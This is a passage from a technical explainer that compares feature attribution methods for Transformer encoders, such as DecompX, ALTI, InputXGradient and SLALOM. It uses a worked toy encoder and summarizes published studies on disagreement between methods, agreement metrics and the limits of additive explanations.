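"Slightly" means the method accounts only for small changes around the observed attention weights. The table leaves out how methods combine layers. Rollout, GlobEnc, ALTI and Value Zeroing all multiply scores across layers, which loses the direction of each contribution.

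Comparing two methods' rows gives a list of possible causes for their disagreement. If ALTI and DecompX disagree, for example, the cause could be the second normalization, the feed-forward network, the head, the sign or the multiplication. DecompX and InputXGradient differ in fewer ways, because freezing some of InputXGradient's steps turns it into DecompX, apart from the biases.

### The small encoder's scores side by side

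The small encoder has no normalization, feed-forward network or separate head, so only a few of these possible causes apply. The last row gives its blank-out scores, measured here as the drop in the class score when a zero vector replaces one token. For the signed methods, the last column sums the absolute differences between their scores and the blank-out scores.

| Method | C | a | b | Total distance |
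|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| Rollout | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Norms with the residual connection, as in GlobEnc | 0.581 | 0.145 | 0.274 | |
| ALTI | 0.857 | 0 | 0.143 | |
| Value Zeroing | 0.001 | 0.262 | 0.738 | |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 1.264 | 0.719 | 0.463 | |
| DecompX | 0 | +0.3 | −0.4 | 0.667 |
| AttnLRP | +0.099 | +0.249 | −0.2 | 0.819 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | +0.135 | +0.345 | −0.579 | 0.666 |
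| InputXGradient | +0.396 | +0.696 | −0.4 | 0.133 |
| Blank-out score | +0.4 | +0.567 | −0.4 | |

InputXGradient comes much closer to the blank-out scores than DecompX because tokens in this encoder also affect the class score by changing the attention weights. C's value vector contributes nothing to the class score, but C supplies the query. Without a query, all three attention weights become 1/3, which lowers the score by 0.4. DecompX holds the attention weights fixed, so it gives C a score of 0 and leaves out the 0.267 of a's effect that comes from its flag. Token b has a key of 0, so replacing it doesn't change the attention weights, and both methods get its effect exactly right.

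InputXGradient's score for a is still too high. Removing only a's value lowers the class score by 0.3, and removing only its flag lowers it by 0.4, for a total of 0.7. Removing both lowers it by only 0.567, because part of the flag's effect comes from drawing attention to the value, which is now gone too.

One example does not rank the methods, and this one gives a different answer as soon as several tokens disappear together:

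| Tokens replaced by zeros | Fall in class score | Sum of InputXGradient scores | Sum of DecompX scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and a | +0.567 | +1.091 | +0.3 |
| C and b | −0.267 | −0.004 | −0.4 |
| a and b | −0.1 | +0.296 | −0.1 |
| All three | −0.1 | +0.691 | −0.1 |

DecompX is now closer in every row. InputXGradient counts the joint effect of C's query and a's flag twice, while DecompX leaves it out. Leaving it out causes a smaller error here when both tokens are removed.

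The result for single tokens depends on the numbers too. If a's flag were 5 instead of 1, the softmax would be saturated and InputXGradient would lose almost all of its advantage, with a total distance of 1.51 compared with 1.65 for DecompX.

### "Hat", [CLS] and "pictures"

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* gives an example in which three kinds of method favour three different tokens. A fine-tuned BERT must fill in a masked verb with "were" or "is", and the verb's subject is "pictures". Value Zeroing points to "pictures". Gradient methods tend to highlight "hat", a singular noun that could lead the model to choose "is", and attention-based scores tend to focus on [CLS]. Blanking out "pictures" lowers the correct verb's probability by 0.99, so the model depends on the subject.

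The [CLS] result is easier to explain. The training loss was computed only on the prediction at the masked position, so the [CLS] output was never trained directly. Heads can also put a lot of weight on special tokens whose value vectors are short, and raw weights and rollout would count that full weight however short the vector is.

The methods may disagree about "hat" partly because the scores lose their signs. The paper rescales every method's scores so that they are positive and sum to 1. If "hat" pushed the model towards "is", a gradient method's score could reflect a real effect but, without its sign, look like support for "were".

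The blank-out test could not have revealed such an effect. A fall of 0.99 means the correct verb's probability started at 0.99 or higher, so removing a word that lowered it could raise it by at most 0.01.

The two methods also have different targets. The gradients are taken from the correct verb's score alone, whereas the blank-out scores use a probability computed from only the two verbs' scores. A word that raised the scores of "were" and "is" equally would show up in the gradients but would not change that probability.

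Taking signed gradients of the difference between the two verbs' scores would test both explanations. InputXGradient might still perform poorly, though. Arras and colleagues computed attributions for that difference, and on BERT InputXGradient still identified the subject far less often than the norm of the plain gradient did.

### "Or bolted"

In the second case, the sentence pair from Modarressi and colleagues, ALTI and GlobEnc highlight "or bolted". DecompX gives these words little weight for the predicted label, entailment, and more for contradiction.

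The component table suggests that the classification head is the most likely cause of the disagreement. The head computes the scores for all three classes from the final [CLS] vector, so a token can contribute a lot to that vector while barely changing the entailment score. Similarly, C in the small encoder adds to the output vector but not to the class score.

If this is right, the methods measure different things, so there is no need to decide which is correct about "or bolted". But the example only shows that DecompX's scores fit the explanation. One way to test it is to run DecompX without the head and score each token by the length of its part of the [CLS] vector. If "or bolted" then ranks high, the head accounts for the disagreement. Another is to mask the two words and read all three class scores, not the probabilities. If the explanation holds, the contradiction score should change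 and the entailment score should stay about the same.

### How much methods agree

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) measured agreement on five datasets. They explained the predictions of DistilBERT and a bidirectional LSTM on 500 texts per dataset for each of three training runs. The table gives the lowest and highest average Kendall's τ over the datasets. Grad-SHAP approximates Shapley values using Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP approximates them using DeepLIFT.

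| Pair | DistilBERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.87 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.65 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.22 to 0.81 |
| Attention and any of the others | 0.05 to 0.27 | 0.01 to 0.32 |

"Attention" here means rollout on DistilBERT and the raw weights on the LSTM. On DistilBERT, only methods with a shared implementation agree even moderately. Two approximations of the same Shapley values hardly agree. An earlier version of the study, *Order in the Court*, left out the closely related pairs and found that the average τ between non-attention methods was 0.11 on DistilBERT and 0.43 on the LSTM.

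These values are low partly because Kendall's τ counts every pair of tokens equally, including pairs that hardly matter. For one film review, most of the heatmaps looked much alike and highlighted the word "technically", yet the average τ was 0.01.

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, use an invented seven-word review to show how rank correlation can understate agreement. Two methods score the word "great" at 1.00 and 0.80, and rank the other six words, which all score between 0.01 and 0.06, in opposite orders. Kendall's τ, which compares only ranks, is −0.43, although both methods clearly pick out the same word. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.99.

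Jukić and colleagues therefore prefer Pearson's correlation. It gives higher agreement on DistilBERT, for example 0.54 instead of 0.31 for Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP on SST-2. But a single large score can determine the correlation. In the invented review, it would be −1 without "great". Pearson's correlation is therefore good for checking whether two methods find the same main word, but poor for comparing how they score the other words. Neely and colleagues report that switching to it gave similar results on their data, so near-ties can't explain all the disagreement.

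Some of the disagreement seems to come from the model. Jukić and colleagues retrained DistilBERT with a penalty that keeps each hidden vector close to its own token's input vector, and the average τ between methods rose from 0.15 to 0.33 on SST-2. This limits how much the vectors mix, which fits the earlier finding that attention explains less once an encoder has mixed the words.

#### The choice of k

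Users usually look at only a few highlighted words. When Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 had run into disagreeing explanations, and most looked at the top five to ten features. Krishna and colleagues therefore propose measures for the k features with the largest absolute scores:

```
feature agreement = features in both top-k lists / k
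sign agreement    = features in both lists with the same sign / k
rank agreement    = features in both lists at the same rank / k
```

For DecompX and InputXGradient on the small encoder, these give:

| k | Feature agreement | Sign agreement | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The same two lists therefore agree completely or not at all, depending on k and the measure. Near-ties can also affect agreement. InputXGradient's scores for b and C have absolute values of 0.400 and 0.396, so a change of 0.005 could replace b with C in the top two.

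Feature agreement is always 1 when k equals the number of tokens, and two random rankings of n tokens have an expected feature agreement of k/n. On news texts classified by an LSTM, Krishna and colleagues used k = 11, a quarter of the average text length, so chance would give about 0.25. Feature agreement between plain gradients and InputXGradient was 0.61. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

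Longer texts make agreement harder for a fixed k. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) compared methods on models that summarize news. The best pair of methods reached a feature agreement of 0.75 on one dataset, but only 0.6 on another with longer articles.

In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) derive k, the number of tokens selected, from each method's own scores. They select a token if its score exceeds both neighbours' scores and the text's average. On sentence pairs classified by DistilBERT, this selected an average of 4.5 tokens for a SHAP variant and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, while human annotators had marked about four. Much of the apparent gain in agreement comes from comparing with a poorly chosen fixed k. InputXGradient's agreement with other methods rose by 0.10 compared with a fixed k of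 1, but by only 0.01 compared with a k of 5.

Their agreement measure is the share of methods that selected a token, averaged over all tokens that at least one method selected. With two methods and a fixed k, it is therefore 0.5 even when the two lists have no token in common.

InputXGradient and Integrated Gradients were among the methods with the lowest agreement at fixed k. Low agreement would be expected for InputXGradient if the software took its signed scores before BERT's first normalization, where they carry almost no information about the tokens.

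A follow-up, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), notes that earlier ways of choosing k dynamically did not explicitly account for negative scores. This matters for DecompX because the word that most strongly opposes a prediction would have a negative score, making it a trough rather than a peak.

Even two estimates of the same quantity can disagree in the lower ranks. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compared two approximations of Shapley values on models of relational databases. They agreed strongly about the top columns but often diverged as k, the number of top columns compared, grew. Many scores were nearly identical without being exact ties. For any method that uses random samples, it therefore makes sense to first check how well two runs agree.

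None of these studies compared ALTI with DecompX. Low agreement is weak evidence against any one method. Neely and colleagues point out that judging explanations by agreement assumes a single ideal ranking, and that several rankings may describe a model equally well.

### An order of checks

Sarpong and Commey recommend starting an investigation by confirming that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, and only then comparing how they treat missing features. For an encoder, the following order puts the cheap checks first:

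1. Use the same target. Both methods should explain the same class and the same quantity, whether that is a class score, a probability or a difference between two scores. They should also both score word pieces or both score whole words. If one method has no target, as with ALTI, the disagreement may end here.

2. Use the same sign convention. In the small encoder, DecompX's signed scores put the tokens in the order a, C, b, and Value Zeroing puts them in the order b, a, C, for a Kendall's τ of −0.33. Ranked by absolute value, DecompX's order is also b, a, C, and τ is 1.

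3. Treat special tokens the same way. ALTI and rollout both rank C first, which gives them a τ of 0.33. Leave C out, and τ is −1, because they disagree about the only two words. DecompX should also include its biases here, because [SEP] otherwise gets inflated scores.

4. Freeze or release one component at a time. In the small encoder, freezing the attention weights turns InputXGradient's scores into DecompX's, so the weights explain the whole difference. In BERT, several components differ at once and their errors can offset each other, as they did when Mehri and colleagues removed their gradient repairs. It is safer to work from both ends, freezing each component alone in one method and releasing each alone in the other.

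5. Mask tokens singly, then in groups. If masking two words together has the same effect as the two single effects added up, the methods disagree about the size of separate contributions. Otherwise the words interact, as "great" and "amusing" may in a positive review, and the methods may be dividing a shared effect differently.

You et al. applied the fourth step layer by layer on BERT and found that freezing attention did not help in every layer. In earlier layers, letting relevance pass through the attention weights could bring the scores closer to the blank-out scores. A component can therefore explain a disagreement in some layers but not in others.

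The last step requires the same caution as any masking test. In the small encoder, masking single tokens and masking groups of tokens produced opposite results.

### What a single list of scores cannot do

People often read an attribution as a set of weights that add up. If "great" scores 0.5 and "funny" scores 0.3, removing both should lower the class score by 0.8. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a Transformer cannot work this way in general. In an additive model, every token t_i has a fixed weight, which may depend on its position i:

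```
F(t_1, …, t_n) = b + Σ_i w_i(t_i)
```

The proof uses texts that repeat one word. Attention weights sum to 1, so attention returns a weighted average of the value vectors. If every token is the word "perfect", these vectors are identical, and their average is the same however many copies there are. The residual connection adds the same vector each time, so every position leaves the first layer with the same vector, regardless of the number of copies. The same argument applies to each later layer. The output is therefore the same for one "perfect" as for ten, whereas an additive model would add the word's weight for each copy. The only exceptions are models whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

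BERT does not quite meet the proof's conditions, because it adds a position vector to every token and the proof assumes there are none. Leemann and colleagues reply that the feed-forward network would then have to undo the softmax for every possible text, which they consider impossible for networks of reasonable size. A fixed [CLS] token also breaks the exact argument, because the average shifts as the repeated word takes a larger share of the attention.

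The small encoder does have such a token, but the result is still far from additive. With C and n copies of token b, the class score is −2n/(n + 1), which is −1 for one copy, −1.33 for two and −1.82 for ten. The score never falls below −2, however many copies there are.

Trained models behaved much as the theory suggests. Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words with known additive weights and trained several networks to classify them. When they repeated the word "perfect" different numbers of times, the outputs of a simple fully connected network came close to the correct line, while the Transformers' outputs were almost constant. Adding layers did not help. SHAP should have given each copy a score of 1.5, but on BERT and GPT-2 its scores were too high for short texts and too low for long ones.

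Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each token two scores, a value v and an importance s:

```
F(t) = Σ_i α_i v(t_i)        α_i = exp(s(t_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(t_j))
```

The value is what the token would contribute alone, and the importance sets how much it counts next to other tokens. As long as C supplies the query, the small encoder has exactly this form:

| Token | Value v | Importance s |
|---|---|---|
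| C | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.5 | ln 3 |
| b | −2 | 0 |

These six numbers give the correct class score whichever tokens are hidden from attention, as long as at least one remains. For example, when b is hidden, the class score is (3 × 0.5)/(1 + 3) = 0.375. Token a's flag now has its own column, whereas the other methods had to credit it to a, share it with C or leave it out.

Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews and used each explanation to predict the change in the output. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of LRP, the next best method. SLALOM had an advantage because it was fitted to outputs for texts with tokens removed, but LIME was also fitted to such outputs and did no better than the other additive methods.

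This experiment matters because the theorem rules out only an additive formula that is exact for all texts. A good additive approximation could still exist near a particular review. The measured errors suggest that the accuracy of such approximations is limited in practice, and that the methods tested have roughly reached that limit.

Single lists of scores did much better when only their order counted. In a test on film reviews that inserted tokens by rank, where lower is better, SHAP averaged 0.032 over three models and LRP 0.041. SLALOM also scored 0.032, after Leemann and colleagues combined its two scores into one by multiplying v by exp(s). In the small encoder, this product is 0 for C, 1.5 for a and −2 for b, each five times the DecompX score.

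The theorem is also compatible with conservation. DecompX's values of 0, 0.3 and −0.4 still divide the class score for this text exactly, with the attention weights held fixed. They do not predict the score for a text with different words, because its attention weights would also differ.
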